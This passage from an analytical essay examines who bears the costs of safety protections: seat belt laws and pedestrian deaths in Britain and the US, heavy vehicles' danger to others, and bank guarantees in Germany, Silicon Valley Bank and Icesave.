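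Police records miss many drunk drivers, so Broughton compared casualties between 10 pm and 4 am, when drink-driving is most common, with casualties during the rest of the day. Better cars and roads should reduce casualties at all hours, while a fall in drink-driving should reduce them mainly at night. Night-time casualties fell sharply relative to daytime ones in early 1983. The ratio had been falling since about 1980 and kept falling for years afterwards, so the new Act can account for only part of the decline.

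Adams argued that breath testing, rather than belts, had saved the drivers. Nearly all the drivers spared in 1983 were from the group that had been drinking, and Adams asked why belts would mainly save them. It is a good question, especially since people were less likely to wear belts at night. But a fall in drunk driving should also have saved rear passengers, who ride with the same drivers, and only front-seat deaths fell. People changing seats explains some of that difference, but probably not most of it, because combined deaths and serious injuries fell by 30% among front-seat passengers and rose by only 3% among rear passengers. Leonard Evans added that other factors rarely produce a change as large as the 23% drop in front-seat deaths found in a simple before-and-after count.

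The crackdown could have hidden some of the harm belts did to pedestrians. Fewer drunk drivers should mean fewer pedestrian deaths, so if deaths still rose by 8%, carelessness among other drivers may have added more than 8%. But some drinkers who left the car at home may have died walking back along dark roads. Harvey and Durbin's estimates don't separate these effects. A breakdown of pedestrian deaths by hour would help to separate them, because if belts made ordinary drivers careless, deaths should have risen in the daytime as well.

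### What Parliament heard

The belt law was due to lapse after three years unless Parliament renewed it, and the Commons debated it on 13 January 1986. According to Hansard, Mitchell said that the law was preventing at least 200 deaths and 7,000 serious injuries a year, and that there was "no material evidence" that belts encouraged drivers to take risks.

The figure of 200 lives saved a year was cautious because it rested on the assumption that the law caused every extra death among rear passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. Without that assumption, Mitchell said, the saving would be 450 to 500. The government's own worst case was therefore 250 to 300 extra deaths a year among people the law didn't cover, though some of those were rear passengers who had probably moved from the front seats.

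Ivan Lawrence, the MP who led the opposition to the law, said in a speech that deaths had risen by 27% among rear passengers, by at least 14% among pedestrians and by more than 40% among cyclists. His figures for pedestrians and cyclists are far above Harvey and Durbin's estimates of 8% and 13%. He may have taken the 40% from their finding about cyclists killed by cars and applied it to all cyclists. Lawrence also asked whether breath testing could account for all 200 lives saved. Mitchell replied that deaths had begun to fall in February, when the belt law started, and not in May.

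The two sides also disagreed about evidence from abroad. Adams had claimed that countries with belt laws did no better than countries without them. The Department of Transport tested this claim in a study it never published, which is apparently the subject of Adams's *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report*. Waller told the Commons that the study had found more pedestrian injuries after the law in all eight European countries it examined, and that the odds against this were 256 to 1. The chance of eight heads in eight coin tosses is 1 in 256, but the countries' results weren't independent, as coin tosses are. All eight countries passed their laws between 1973 and 1976, around the time of the oil crisis, which disrupted traffic across Europe. Austin Mitchell, who supported the law, answered with figures for 21 countries over ten years. Road deaths had risen by an average of 6.6% where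 there was no belt law and fallen by 17.8% where there was one. These comparisons depended heavily on the starting year, which was 1973 for Adams and 1970 for the law's supporters.

Roger Moate mocked the idea, asking whether Britain should abolish brakes because they make drivers careless. But brakes, unlike belts, also protect pedestrians. Waller said that a change in driving too small for anyone to notice could still kill people. Drivers saved by belts could write to thank the minister, he said, but the graves of people killed by careless drivers "bear no distinguishing signs". The House renewed the law by 217 votes to 25.

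### American states

American states passed belt laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. Unlike a study of Britain alone, this comparison can separate the effect of the laws from the effect of anything that changed across the whole country at once, such as safer cars. Some states passed *primary* laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Others passed *secondary* laws, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else.

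Early results conflicted. In *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States*, Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988) found no change in non-occupant death rates in the first eight states to pass belt laws. William Evans and John Graham, the co-editor of *Risk versus Risk*, compared states from 1984 to 1987 and, according to Cohen and Einav, found that belt laws significantly increased non-occupant deaths. But Evans and Graham had only four years of data, and they measured the effect of having a law without knowing how many people in each state wore belts.

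Cohen and Einav collected data on belt use for 1983 to 1997 and tried three methods. The table gives the change in deaths per mile driven that goes with a 10% increase in belt use, for example from 50% to 55%.

| Method | Occupant deaths | Non-occupant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Compare states directly | +1.1% | +1.5% |
| Compare each state with itself over time | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Use only the changes in belt use that laws caused | −1.3% | −0.4% (not significant) |

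In the first row, pedestrians die more often where more people wear belts, probably because people buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. The pedestrian deaths alone look like support for Peltzman, but occupants seem to die more often in those places too, which makes little sense given how well belts work in a crash. Cohen and Einav think some earlier studies found compensation because they overlooked the effect of dangerous roads on belt use.

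The second method removes fixed differences between states, such as mountain roads or bad winters. It fails if danger changes over time, as when a state has a bad year and responds with a campaign for belts. To deal with that, Cohen and Einav used the laws as an *instrument*, meaning something that changes belt use but has no other connection with deaths. The method has two steps:

1. They estimated how much each kind of law raised belt use. A secondary law added about 11 percentage points, a primary law about 22, and an upgrade from secondary to primary about 13.
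2. They used those estimates to predict belt use in each state and year, and then tested whether deaths followed the predicted figure. The prediction leaves out changes in belt use that drivers made because their roads had become more dangerous.

This method works only if states didn't time their laws to follow changes in deaths, and if the laws affected deaths only through belt use. On timing, Cohen and Einav cite a government survey in which crowded legislative agendas and politics decided when bills passed, and they found no link between the timing of the laws and earlier trends in deaths. The second condition is harder to check. A state that passes a belt law may also run a general safety campaign, or its police may stop more cars. Either could protect pedestrians and hide the effect of drivers becoming more careless.

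Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of compensating behavior by drivers, but their estimate for non-occupants is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.7% fall to a 1.9% rise in deaths for each 10% increase in belt use. Average belt use before the first law was 31%, so a primary law that added 22 points could have increased non-occupant deaths by up to 11% without contradicting their data.

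However, when they left out belt use and related the logarithm of non-occupant deaths directly to the laws, primary laws were associated with a statistically significant rise of about 9% in those deaths. They could not explain the rise but doubted that compensation caused it, because it vanished when they used plain death rates and did not appear in their analysis of belt use.

### What 22 more years of data showed

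*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis of the laws, got nearly the same numbers, and then extended the data to 2019, adding years in which 21 states upgraded from secondary to primary laws. It also used a newer method that compares adopters with states that never passed that kind of law, because the usual method can compare later adopters with states that already have a law, which distorts the result if a law's effect grows over time.

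Primary seat belt laws reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. In the main estimates, no kind of belt law had a detectable effect on non-occupant deaths. Non-occupant deaths showed no unusual trend in the years before a primary law and no jump after it.

Two alternative versions are less reassuring. The first uses logarithms to measure percentage changes in each state's death rate rather than changes in the number of deaths per mile. For 1983 to 1997, it shows the rise that Cohen and Einav found under primary laws, at about 10%. With data to 2019, the rise is about 8% and no longer statistically significant. With the newer method, secondary laws are associated with a rise of about 5%, significant only at the 10% level.

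The logarithmic version deserves more weight than either paper gives it. If drivers crash 5% more often, pedestrian deaths should rise by about 5% in every state, not by the same number per mile, and logarithms fit that prediction better. But they also make a few deaths in a small state look like a large change, and these estimates count Wyoming as heavily as California.

The second alternative gives more weight to states with more people. With this weighting, upgrades to a primary law are associated with a statistically significant rise of about 14% in non-occupant deaths for 1983 to 1997, and the significance is high. But only five states and the District of Columbia upgraded in that period, three of the six in the last three months of 1997. California upgraded in 1993 and has by far the most people, so the result largely reflects what happened there. Adding later upgrades to the data lowers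 the estimate to about 3%, which is no longer significant, although the newer method still gives a significant 9%.

### How large a rise the data can't exclude

An imprecise study can find "no detectable effect" even when the effect is large. The table therefore shows the top of the 95% confidence interval for each of Anderson and colleagues' estimates for primary laws, calculated by adding 1.96 standard errors to the estimate. "Direct" laws are primary from the start, and "all" also includes laws later upgraded to primary.

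| Estimate for primary laws | Change in non-occupant deaths | Largest rise not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 1983–1997 | −2% | 6% |
| Direct, 1983–2019 | −4% | 13% |
| Direct, 1983–2019, newer method | −7% | 11% |
| All, 1983–2019, newer method | −7% | 7% |
| Direct, 1983–1997, logarithms | +10% | 23% |
| Direct, 1983–2019, logarithms | +8% | 21% |

The published figures for the first four rows have only one significant digit, so these limits are rough. The 13%, for instance, could be anything from about 9% to 16%.

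A 7% rise in the roughly 5,000 non-occupant deaths a year would be 350 extra deaths, and a 21% rise would be 1,050. Reducing 35,000 occupant deaths by 5% to 9% would save between 1,750 and 3,150 people. Even at the highest of these limits, primary laws save more people than they kill, whatever one thinks of trading one group's lives for another's. The fall in occupant deaths also rules out risk homeostasis for belts, since it shows that drivers did not offset the whole benefit by driving less safely.

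The data are much less informative about small effects. Every interval in the table easily includes both no rise and the 3% rise that would explain the American shortfall in lives saved. To detect a 3% rise reliably, a study would need a standard error of about 1%, but the pooled estimate for all primary laws has one of about 7%. More years of the same data won't make the estimate precise enough, because every state except New Hampshire already has a belt law for adults. American belt laws probably didn't kill pedestrians and cyclists in large numbers, but they could have killed a hundred or two a year, too few for these studies to detect.

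## Heavy vehicles that protect their occupants and endanger others

Unlike a seat belt, a heavy vehicle can endanger others without any change in how its owner drives, because some of the protection it gives its occupants increases the harm to whoever it hits. Those at risk include people in lighter cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

### Weight and height in a collision

How badly a crash hurts someone depends largely on how much their speed changes in a fraction of a second. Suppose a 5,000 lb pickup and a 3,000 lb car, each travelling at 40 mph, collide head-on and lock together. A collision doesn't change the total momentum (mass times velocity), so the wreckage moves in the pickup's direction at:

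(5,000 × 40 − 3,000 × 40) ÷ (5,000 + 3,000) = 10 mph

The pickup slows from 40 mph to 10 mph, a change of 30 mph. The car goes from 40 mph forwards to 10 mph backwards, a change of 50 mph. Whatever the vehicles weigh, the two changes add up to 80 mph, their closing speed. Making one vehicle heavier reduces its own change and increases the other's by the same amount.

| Your vehicle | Other vehicle | Your change of speed | The other driver's |
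|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 lb | 3,000 lb | 40 mph | 40 mph |
| 5,000 lb | 3,000 lb | 30 mph | 50 mph |
| 3,000 lb | 5,000 lb | 50 mph | 30 mph |
| 5,000 lb | 5,000 lb | 40 mph | 40 mph |

Size can protect a vehicle's occupants without endangering others. Sam Monfort, a statistician at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains in *Vehicle size and weight* that a long front has more room to crumple before the damage reaches the occupants. In 2019, the institute crashed a midsize SUV into a small car and a large car into a minicar. Both smaller vehicles did poorly, despite good ratings in the institute's usual tests. The usual front test drives a vehicle into a fixed barrier, which is like hitting another vehicle of the same weight.

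For pedestrians, a vehicle's weight matters much less, because any car is many times heavier than a person. By the same arithmetic, a 3,000 lb car travelling at 30 mph changes a 150 lb pedestrian's speed by 28.6 mph, and a 6,000 lb pickup changes it by 29.3 mph. The shape of the front matters more than the weight. A low bonnet hits the legs, and the pedestrian tends to roll onto it. A tall front hits the torso or head and is more likely to throw the person forward, where the vehicle may run them over.

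### Separating the vehicle from its driver

People who buy heavy vehicles may also drive more aggressively, so a high death toll among the people they hit doesn't show that weight caused the deaths. The economist Michelle White (2002), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, dealt with part of this problem by studying only what happened once a crash had occurred, so the result can't be affected by pickup drivers crashing more often. She used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999 and controlled for speeding, negligence, seat belt use and the drivers' ages.

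In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), White estimated that replacing a million cars with light trucks (the American category for pickups, vans and usually SUVs) kills between 34 and 93 more people outside the trucks each year. For every fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involve other people.

That ratio is uncertain. In the 2002 version it was 2.6 for pickups and vans but 0.44 for SUVs, so SUVs appeared to prevent more fatal crashes for their own occupants than they caused for others. But an SUV occupant died in only 16 of the SUV collisions in the sample. White's data also gave each vehicle's type but not its weight, so White couldn't separate the effect of weight from that of height or a stiff frame.

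In *Pounds that Kill* (2011), Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer used vehicle identification numbers to find the weights of 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle collisions in eight states. Someone died in about 0.19% of the vehicles. An extra 1,000 lb in one vehicle raised the chance of a death in the other by 47%. After controlling for the drivers' age, sex and seat belt use, they found that the extra weight reduced the chance of a death in the heavier vehicle by about 0.10 percentage points and raised it in the other by about as much. The extra weight therefore mostly moved the risk from one vehicle to the other, as the momentum example implies.

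Anderson and Auffhammer checked in three ways that aggressive drivers weren't producing this result:

- **Collisions between equally heavy vehicles.** If heavy vehicles only looked dangerous because of their drivers, deaths should rise steeply with weight in these collisions too, by perhaps 94% per 1,000 lb, since both drivers would be aggressive. The estimate was a 2% fall, which was not statistically significant.
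- **New versions of the same model.** Manufacturers often change a model's weight when they redesign it, while its buyers probably stay much the same. Using only these changes, the effect was 58%.
- **Passengers.** Each extra occupant adds about 164 lb. The effect of that weight alone was 46% per 1,000 lb, though people may drive differently with passengers.

Each check has a weakness, but driver behaviour would have to bias all three in different ways to explain the result. It is less clear why light trucks were about 40% deadlier to people in the other vehicle than cars of the same weight. Anderson and Auffhammer couldn't rule out that some of this difference came from how light-truck owners drive. The published version of *Pounds That Kill* estimates that an extra 1,000 lb raises the risk of death for people in the other vehicle by 40–50%, and puts the total cost to others at $136 billion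 a year.

These figures leave out any effect of weight on the number of crashes. Heavy vehicles take longer to stop, and their drivers might take more risks because they feel safe, as Peltzman's theory predicts. Anderson and Auffhammer cite a 1984 finding that 4,000 lb vehicles had 39% more accidents than 2,000 lb vehicles, after allowing for drivers' ages. Careless people may choose heavier cars, so the finding doesn't establish risk compensation. But any compensation would add to the harm that weight does by itself.

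### Tall fronts and pedestrian deaths

*Do sports utility vehicles and light truck vehicles cause more severe injuries* (Robinson and Goodman, 2025) combined studies of real crashes in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The studies covered more than 680,000 collisions over 35 years, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A person hit by an SUV or similar vehicle was 44% more likely to die than one hit by a car, and a child was 82% more likely to die.

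Front-end height seems to explain at least some of the extra danger that heavy vehicles pose to pedestrians. In *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*, Tyndall (2024) matched American crash records with vehicle dimensions and found that a 10 cm increase in front-end height was associated with a 22% higher risk of death for the pedestrian. Tyndall estimated that limiting front-end height to 1.25 metres would prevent 509 pedestrian deaths a year.

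American pedestrian deaths have risen by about 75% since around 2009, according to The New York Times' *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs*, while most other wealthy countries have seen no similar rise. Larger vehicles are an obvious possible cause, but *Vehicle Weight Safety Study Academic Report* (Raifman, Griswold and colleagues, 2026), a study ordered by California's legislature, found no clear correlation in the state's data between larger vehicles and injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. It also found that SUVs rose from around 20% of the state's registered vehicles in 2010 to nearly 35% in 2023, and that pedestrian deaths doubled between 2010 and 2022.

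Raifman and colleagues think it is probably too early to see the effect, because cars were still the most common vehicles for most of the period and the analysis didn't control for other causes. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the expected effect is small. If SUVs hit pedestrians as often as other vehicles do and are 44% more likely to kill them, raising their share from 20% to 35% would increase pedestrian deaths by only about 6% (1.154 ÷ 1.088). A change of that size would be hard to spot in state totals that also rise and fall with the economy. The 509 deaths in Tyndall's estimate are about 7% of the 7,522 American pedestrian deaths in 2022. The contribution could be larger, because SUVs may also hit more pedestrians due to their larger blind spots, and vehicles of every type have grown. But the switch to SUVs probably explains only a minor part of the rise.

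In the California data, Raifman and colleagues also found no sign that speed and vehicle type were correlated. This is modest evidence that people in large vehicles do not use their extra protection to drive faster. If they did, more of their serious crashes should have involved speeding. They could still be taking other risks, such as paying less attention.

### Are buyers in an arms race?

White and many later economists describe the growing size of American vehicles as an arms race. Families buy heavy vehicles partly for protection, which makes the roads more dangerous for everyone else. Other drivers then have more reason to buy heavy vehicles too, but pedestrians can't protect themselves this way.

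White illustrated the effect on total harm with an invented town that has ten crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if they are mismatched. With only light vehicles, the annual cost is $150. As people switch, it rises to $190 when 40% of vehicles are heavy, then falls to $100 when all of them are. The cost stays above $150 until 80% of vehicles are heavy, and meanwhile people who can't afford to switch face a growing risk. The fall to $100 also depends on heavy vehicles being safer when they hit each other, which Anderson and Auffhammer's data don't support. If those crashes also cost $15, the annual cost would return to $150 once all vehicles were heavy, and the town would have paid for bigger vehicles as well.

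A fleet can become too heavy even if buyers aren't reacting to one another, though. In the head-on example, moving from 3,000 lb to 5,000 lb reduces your change of speed by 10 mph whether the other vehicle is light (40 to 30) or heavy (50 to 40), so you have a selfish reason to buy the heavier vehicle in both cases. Other people's heavier vehicles strengthen that reason only if the drop from 50 to 40 lowers your risk of death more than the drop from 40 to 30. It probably does, because the risk climbs steeply with the change of speed, but the extra incentive could still be too weak to change what many people buy.

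In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, Duong and Scott (2025) write that there is "very limited evidence that this feedback loop exists in practice". The loop is hard to observe because people also buy large vehicles for space, and vehicles are not randomly assigned. They studied it through safety ratings, which ignore weight. Using new-car registrations in Texas, they estimated that an IIHS safety award raises a model's sales by about 11%. They then calculated what would happen if the awards accounted for a vehicle's weight and the weight of other vehicles.

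In Duong and Scott's model, when the average vehicle becomes 100 lb heavier, buyers respond by choosing vehicles 7 lb heavier. That increase would lead them to add another half a pound, and the process would soon die out, adding less than 8 lb to the original 100. The calculation concerns a rating system that doesn't exist, and Duong and Scott note that buyers' direct reactions to the vehicles around them could be stronger. Still, it shows that a feedback loop doesn't have to escalate. They also found that an extra 1,000 lb in the opposing vehicle raised the risk of death by 31% in cars from model years 2015 to 2019, less than the 47% that Anderson and Auffhammer found in an older fleet.

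Vehicle weights have also gone down. The average new American vehicle weighed 4,060 lb in 1975 and 3,228 lb in 1980, which Anderson and Auffhammer attribute to petrol prices and fuel economy standards. Weights then rose again as petrol got cheaper, and WardsAuto reports a record average of 4,371 lb for 2023. Fear of other people's vehicles may have contributed to the increase, but it was evidently not strong enough to prevent the earlier fall.

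### Where extra weight stops helping

The safety case for buying a very heavy vehicle has weakened. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits — but substantial dangers* (2025) describes a study that compared fatal two-vehicle crashes in 2011–16 and 2017–22, where the vehicles were one to four years old. The average vehicle weighed 4,000 lb. The table shows the change in annual driver deaths per million registered vehicles associated with an extra 500 lb.

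| Vehicle | Below 4,000 lb: its own driver | Below 4,000 lb: driver of a car it hits | Above 4,000 lb: its own driver | Above 4,000 lb: driver of a car it hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 17 fewer | under 1 more | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV | 13 fewer | 1 more | under 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup | under 1 fewer | 4 more | under 1 fewer | 7 more |

Extra weight in a small car protects the driver and adds almost no danger for others, while in a heavy pickup it endangers others and barely improves the driver's protection. Monfort, who led the study, points out that vehicles above the average weight mostly hit lighter ones. Better airbags have also reduced the safety advantage of large vehicles.

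Momentum alone wouldn't make the benefit stop so abruptly. In the head-on example against a 4,000 lb vehicle, raising your vehicle's weight from 3,500 to 4,000 lb reduces its change of speed by 2.7 mph, and raising it to 4,500 lb reduces it by another 2.4 mph. The death rates also reflect how far and how fast people drive, so the driving habits of people who own the heaviest vehicles may explain some of the levelling-off. Weight above 4,000 lb may still add protection, but the figures give buyers little reason to count on it.

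Design changes have reduced the danger to other people as well. The fronts of older SUVs were so high that they rode over a car's crumple zone. From 2009, manufacturers changed them under a voluntary agreement so that the energy-absorbing parts lined up with those of cars. In 1989–92, drivers of cars were 132% more likely to die in a collision with an SUV than with another car, according to IIHS's *SUVs no longer pose outsize risk to car occupants*. The extra risk was 59% in 2009–12 and 28% in 2013–16, and by 2017–22 it had disappeared. For SUVs over 5,000 lb, the extra risk fell from 90% in 2011–16, when some of the SUVs studied still had the old fronts, to 20% in 2017–22.

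Pickups improved less, going from 2.5 to 1.9 times as deadly to car drivers as other cars were, as Monfort reports in *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022*. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026) reports that, among recent models, very large pickups had 24 deaths of their own drivers and 110 deaths of other drivers per million registered vehicle years, compared with 37 and 53 for all vehicles. Large luxury SUVs had only 10 and 26. These rates account for drivers' age and sex but not for speed or mileage, and the Dodge Charger HEMI, a powerful car, had a higher rate of other-driver deaths than all but one of the pickups.

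The redesigned fronts mainly help people in other cars, which have crumple zones of their own. An energy-absorbing beam at car height does little for a pedestrian if the bonnet above it is still at chest level, so protecting people on foot requires changing the shape of the front.

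## Who bears the losses of protected banks

A bank guarantee shifts losses onto others by law, whereas a heavy vehicle shifts harm through the physics of a crash. When a guaranteed bank can't repay its depositors, the guarantor has to. The guarantor may be the bank's own government or a fund that other banks pay into, and foreign governments have sometimes paid too. The likely cost depends partly on whether guaranteed banks take more risks.

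### Why a guaranteed bank might gamble

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 95 to depositors, whom a guarantor has promised to repay in full. The bank can buy a safe asset that pays 103, or a risky one that pays 120 or 80 with equal chance.

| | Safe asset | Risky asset pays 120 | Risky asset pays 80 | Risky asset, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors receive | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
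| Shareholders receive | 8 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Guarantor pays | 0 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

When shareholders choose the risky asset over the safe one, they gain 4.5 on average and the guarantor loses 7.5. The difference of 3 is wasted, because the risky asset pays 100 on average and the safe one pays 103. Depositors get 95 whatever happens, so they have no reason to care which asset the bank buys.

Without the guarantee, depositors who saw the bank choosing the risky asset would insist on a promise of 110, because they would receive 110 half the time and 80 the other half, which averages 95. Shareholders would then get 10 or nothing, an average of 5, and would do better with the safe asset. This pressure from creditors is called *market discipline*. It works only if depositors can tell what the bank is doing, so a guarantee removes little discipline from a bank whose depositors never understood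 its investments.

Shareholders also gamble less when they have more of their own money at stake. If the bank owed only 80, the safe asset would give them 23 and the risky one an average of 20. With these assets, they prefer the safe one whenever the bank owes less than 86.

A guarantee can also make a bank more careful. Guaranteed banks can borrow cheaply, which increases the future profits they would lose by failing. Economists call the value of these profits the bank's *franchise value*. In the example, shareholders would gain 4.5 from the risky asset, but it gives the bank a 50% chance of failing, so they avoid it if the franchise is worth more than 9 to them (half of 9 is 4.5). We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether guarantees increase gambling.

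### German banks that lost their guarantee

Governments often introduce guarantees in the middle of a crisis, when banks are changing their lending for other reasons, so the effect of the guarantee is hard to isolate. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, avoided this problem by studying what happened when a guarantee ended in a fairly calm period. The German state had guaranteed the debts of the country's savings banks, which are mostly small and belong to local governments. In July 2001, the European authorities ended the guarantee after private banks complained that it was an unfair subsidy. The decision had nothing to do with how risky the savings banks were at the time.

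Gropp and colleagues used the accounts of 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. They calculated a Z-score for each customer from figures such as its profits, sales and debts. A higher score means that the firm is less likely to fail. After the guarantee ended:

- the average borrower's Z-score was 7.5% higher;
- the average loan was about €100,000 smaller, a fall of 17.2%;
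- borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more interest over the risk-free rate, even though they were safer.

The savings banks had dropped some of their riskiest borrowers and become stricter with new ones. The higher interest rates suggest that borrowers had been getting part of the guarantee's value through cheap loans.

Borrowers' average Z-score rose by 0.29 at the savings banks that had lent to the riskiest customers, compared with 0.08 at the other savings banks, as one would expect if the guarantee had been encouraging risk. The extra yield investors required on savings banks' bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points around the announcement, while the yield on other banks' bonds hardly changed.

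Gropp and colleagues then compared the savings banks with 877 German banks that had never had the guarantee. On a logarithmic measure of distance from insolvency, the savings banks improved from 3.18 to 3.68, while the others fell from 4.26 to 3.62. More than half of the difference between those changes comes from the decline at the other banks. The recession of 2002–03 may have hit those banks harder, but it doesn't explain why the savings banks became safer.

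The study's timing is a bigger difficulty, because savings banks could still issue guaranteed debt until July 2005 if it matured by the end of 2015. The study therefore mostly measures how banks behaved when they knew the guarantee would end. Unlike the bank in the example, the savings banks also had no private shareholders to collect the profits, and the law required them to give local firms easy access to credit. Some of their risky lending may have been a public service that local governments wanted.

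The same decision seems to have had the opposite effect on the *Landesbanken*, larger regional banks owned by German states and savings banks, which rely more on bond markets. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,578 loans to German companies. Before July 2001, the Landesbanken's borrowers were about as risky as other banks' borrowers. Afterwards they were clearly riskier, yet the Landesbanken charged between 0.27 and 0.66 percentage points less interest, relative to other banks. The change was largest at the Landesbanken whose credit ratings stood to fall the most.

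Fischer and colleagues blame the four-year transition for the added risk. The Landesbanken's franchise value fell as soon as they knew that cheap borrowing would end, but their creditors were still guaranteed until 2005 and had little reason to watch them. In the example, this is like cutting the franchise value from above 9 to below 9 while the guarantor is still promising to pay. The Landesbanken took more risk when they had less to lose and were still protected, so the result doesn't show that guarantees make banks careful.

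Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, disagree more directly with Gropp and colleagues because they also studied savings banks. They concluded that the Landesbanken passed their higher funding costs on to the savings banks, whose franchise value fell, and that the savings banks responded by taking more risk. The borrowers' accounts are good evidence that savings banks lent to safer businesses. But because the two studies reach opposite conclusions about savings banks, the German evidence can't establish how guarantees affect banks in general.

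### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 two American banks, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank, collapsed within days of each other. The US deposit insurer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), normally covers deposits only up to $250,000. To stop the panic spreading, the authorities used a legal exception to protect every depositor at both banks, including the holders of about $231 billion in uninsured deposits. They did not protect the banks' shareholders or bondholders.

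The FDIC expects the extra protection for uninsured depositors to cost $16.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). Those depositors would otherwise have lost that money, about 7 cents for each uninsured dollar.

By law, the FDIC had to recover the money from the banking industry. It charged the 114 banking organisations (later 110, after mergers) that had more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits at the end of 2022. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) gives the rates as 0.0336% of a bank's uninsured deposits above $5 billion in each of seven quarters, then 0.0297% in the eighth. A bank with $105 billion in uninsured deposits would have paid about $265 million in total.

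These banks were third parties in that they had no say in how SVB invested its money. But they also stood to gain from the rescue, because a wider run would have threatened banks with large uninsured deposits first. How much they gained depends on what would have happened without the rescue. The Congressional Research Service thinks the guarantee may have prevented a wider run, but that the other banks might have coped without it.

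The levy repaid the fund but did little to discourage risk-taking. A careful bank and a reckless one with the same amount of uninsured deposits paid the same levy. No bank could reduce its bill by becoming safer, because the FDIC used deposit figures from before the failures.

SVB's own investors may still bear some of the cost. SVB's former parent company claimed $1.71 billion it had deposited at the bank, and the FDIC had set the levy on the assumption that it would have to pay this claim. At the trial, the FDIC argued that SVB's executives had "gambled" with depositors' money, and the former parent replied that the regulators were judging reasonable decisions with hindsight, according to Sanneh (2026), in *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*. In August 2026 a federal judge found that managers had negligently put yield ahead of safety and ruled that the FDIC could keep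 the money, according to Williams (2026), in *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*. If that ruling becomes final and the FDIC's other estimates hold, the cost of the rescue will fall by about a tenth. The FDIC has said it would return any overpayment to the banks as a discount on their regular insurance premiums.

None of this shows that SVB took risks because it was protected. Its uninsured depositors had no promise of a rescue, and few people had thought the bank was too big to fail. The more plausible worry is that large depositors at other banks will expect a similar rescue and so have less reason to check whether their bank is safe. Bondholders still have a reason to check, because they got no help in 2023.

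A guarantee can also turn out to cost the guarantor nothing. In the 2008–09 crisis, the US government guaranteed part of the losses on $306 billion of Citigroup's assets, never had to pay, and received shares and warrants in return. It still took on risk, just as the guarantor in the example has an expected loss of 7.5 even though it pays nothing half the time.

### Icesave

In 2006 the Icelandic bank Landsbanki began offering British savers an online account called Icesave, and in 2008 it did the same in the Netherlands. Because Landsbanki operated through branches rather than separate local banks, Iceland's guarantee fund was responsible for insuring the deposits, as the law firm CMS explains in *European court rules in favour of Iceland over Icesave*.

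The Icelandic bank Landsbanki attracted many savers with high interest rates. When it failed in the financial crisis, it couldn't pay them back, and the British and Dutch governments covered the cost, according to European CEO's *Iceland saved by EFTA*. The two governments asked Iceland to repay them roughly €4 billion plus interest, according to Brussels Report, an enormous sum for such a small country. Icelandic voters rejected repayment deals in two referendums.

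The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which monitors whether Iceland follows European single-market rules, then took the country to court. It argued that Iceland had broken the EU directive on deposit insurance by failing to make sure that Icesave's savers got the minimum compensation. The EFTA Court (2013) rejected this, holding that the directive did not oblige the state to ensure payment in a systemic crisis as large as Iceland's and left largely open what should happen when a guarantee fund could not pay depositors.

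By the time of the ruling, the sale of Landsbanki's assets had repaid about 90% of what the bank owed to foreign governments, according to The Independent's *'Total victory' for Iceland over UK in saga of Icesave depositors*, so British and Dutch taxpayers weren't left with the whole bill. Until that money arrived, the two governments carried the risk that the assets would sell for much less, and under the ruling they would have had no claim on the Icelandic state for the shortfall.

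Taxpayers on both sides could fairly say they never chose this risk. The British and Dutch had no vote in Iceland, whose fund insured the accounts, and Icelanders had not agreed to underwrite a private bank's expansion abroad. The court applied the directive as it stood in 2008, and the EU has since strengthened its deposit-insurance rules, so a similar case could end differently today.

Icesave is better evidence about who bears a bank's losses than about why banks take risks. A deposit guarantee may have led savers to accept a high interest rate without asking how Landsbanki could afford it, but nobody can observe how the bank would have behaved without the guarantee.

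### Supervisors and losses abroad

A supervisor can also let outsiders' losses grow by waiting too long to step in. Suppose the bank in the example is about to buy the risky asset, and its supervisor cares only about people in its own country. Whether the supervisor steps in will depend on which countries the shareholders and the guarantor are in.

| Shareholders | Guarantor | Home country's gain or loss if the bank gambles |
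|---|---|---|
| At home | At home | 4.5 − 7.5 = −3 |
| At home | Abroad | +4.5 |
| Abroad | At home | −7.5 |
| Half at home, half abroad | Half at home, half abroad | 2.25 − 3.75 = −1.5 |

The supervisor lets the bank gamble only in the second row, where shareholders at home get the gains and foreigners bear the losses. In the third row, the supervisor is biased the other way and would block even a gamble whose gains to foreign shareholders exceeded the losses at home. In the last row, the two biases cancel out and the supervisor makes the right decision.

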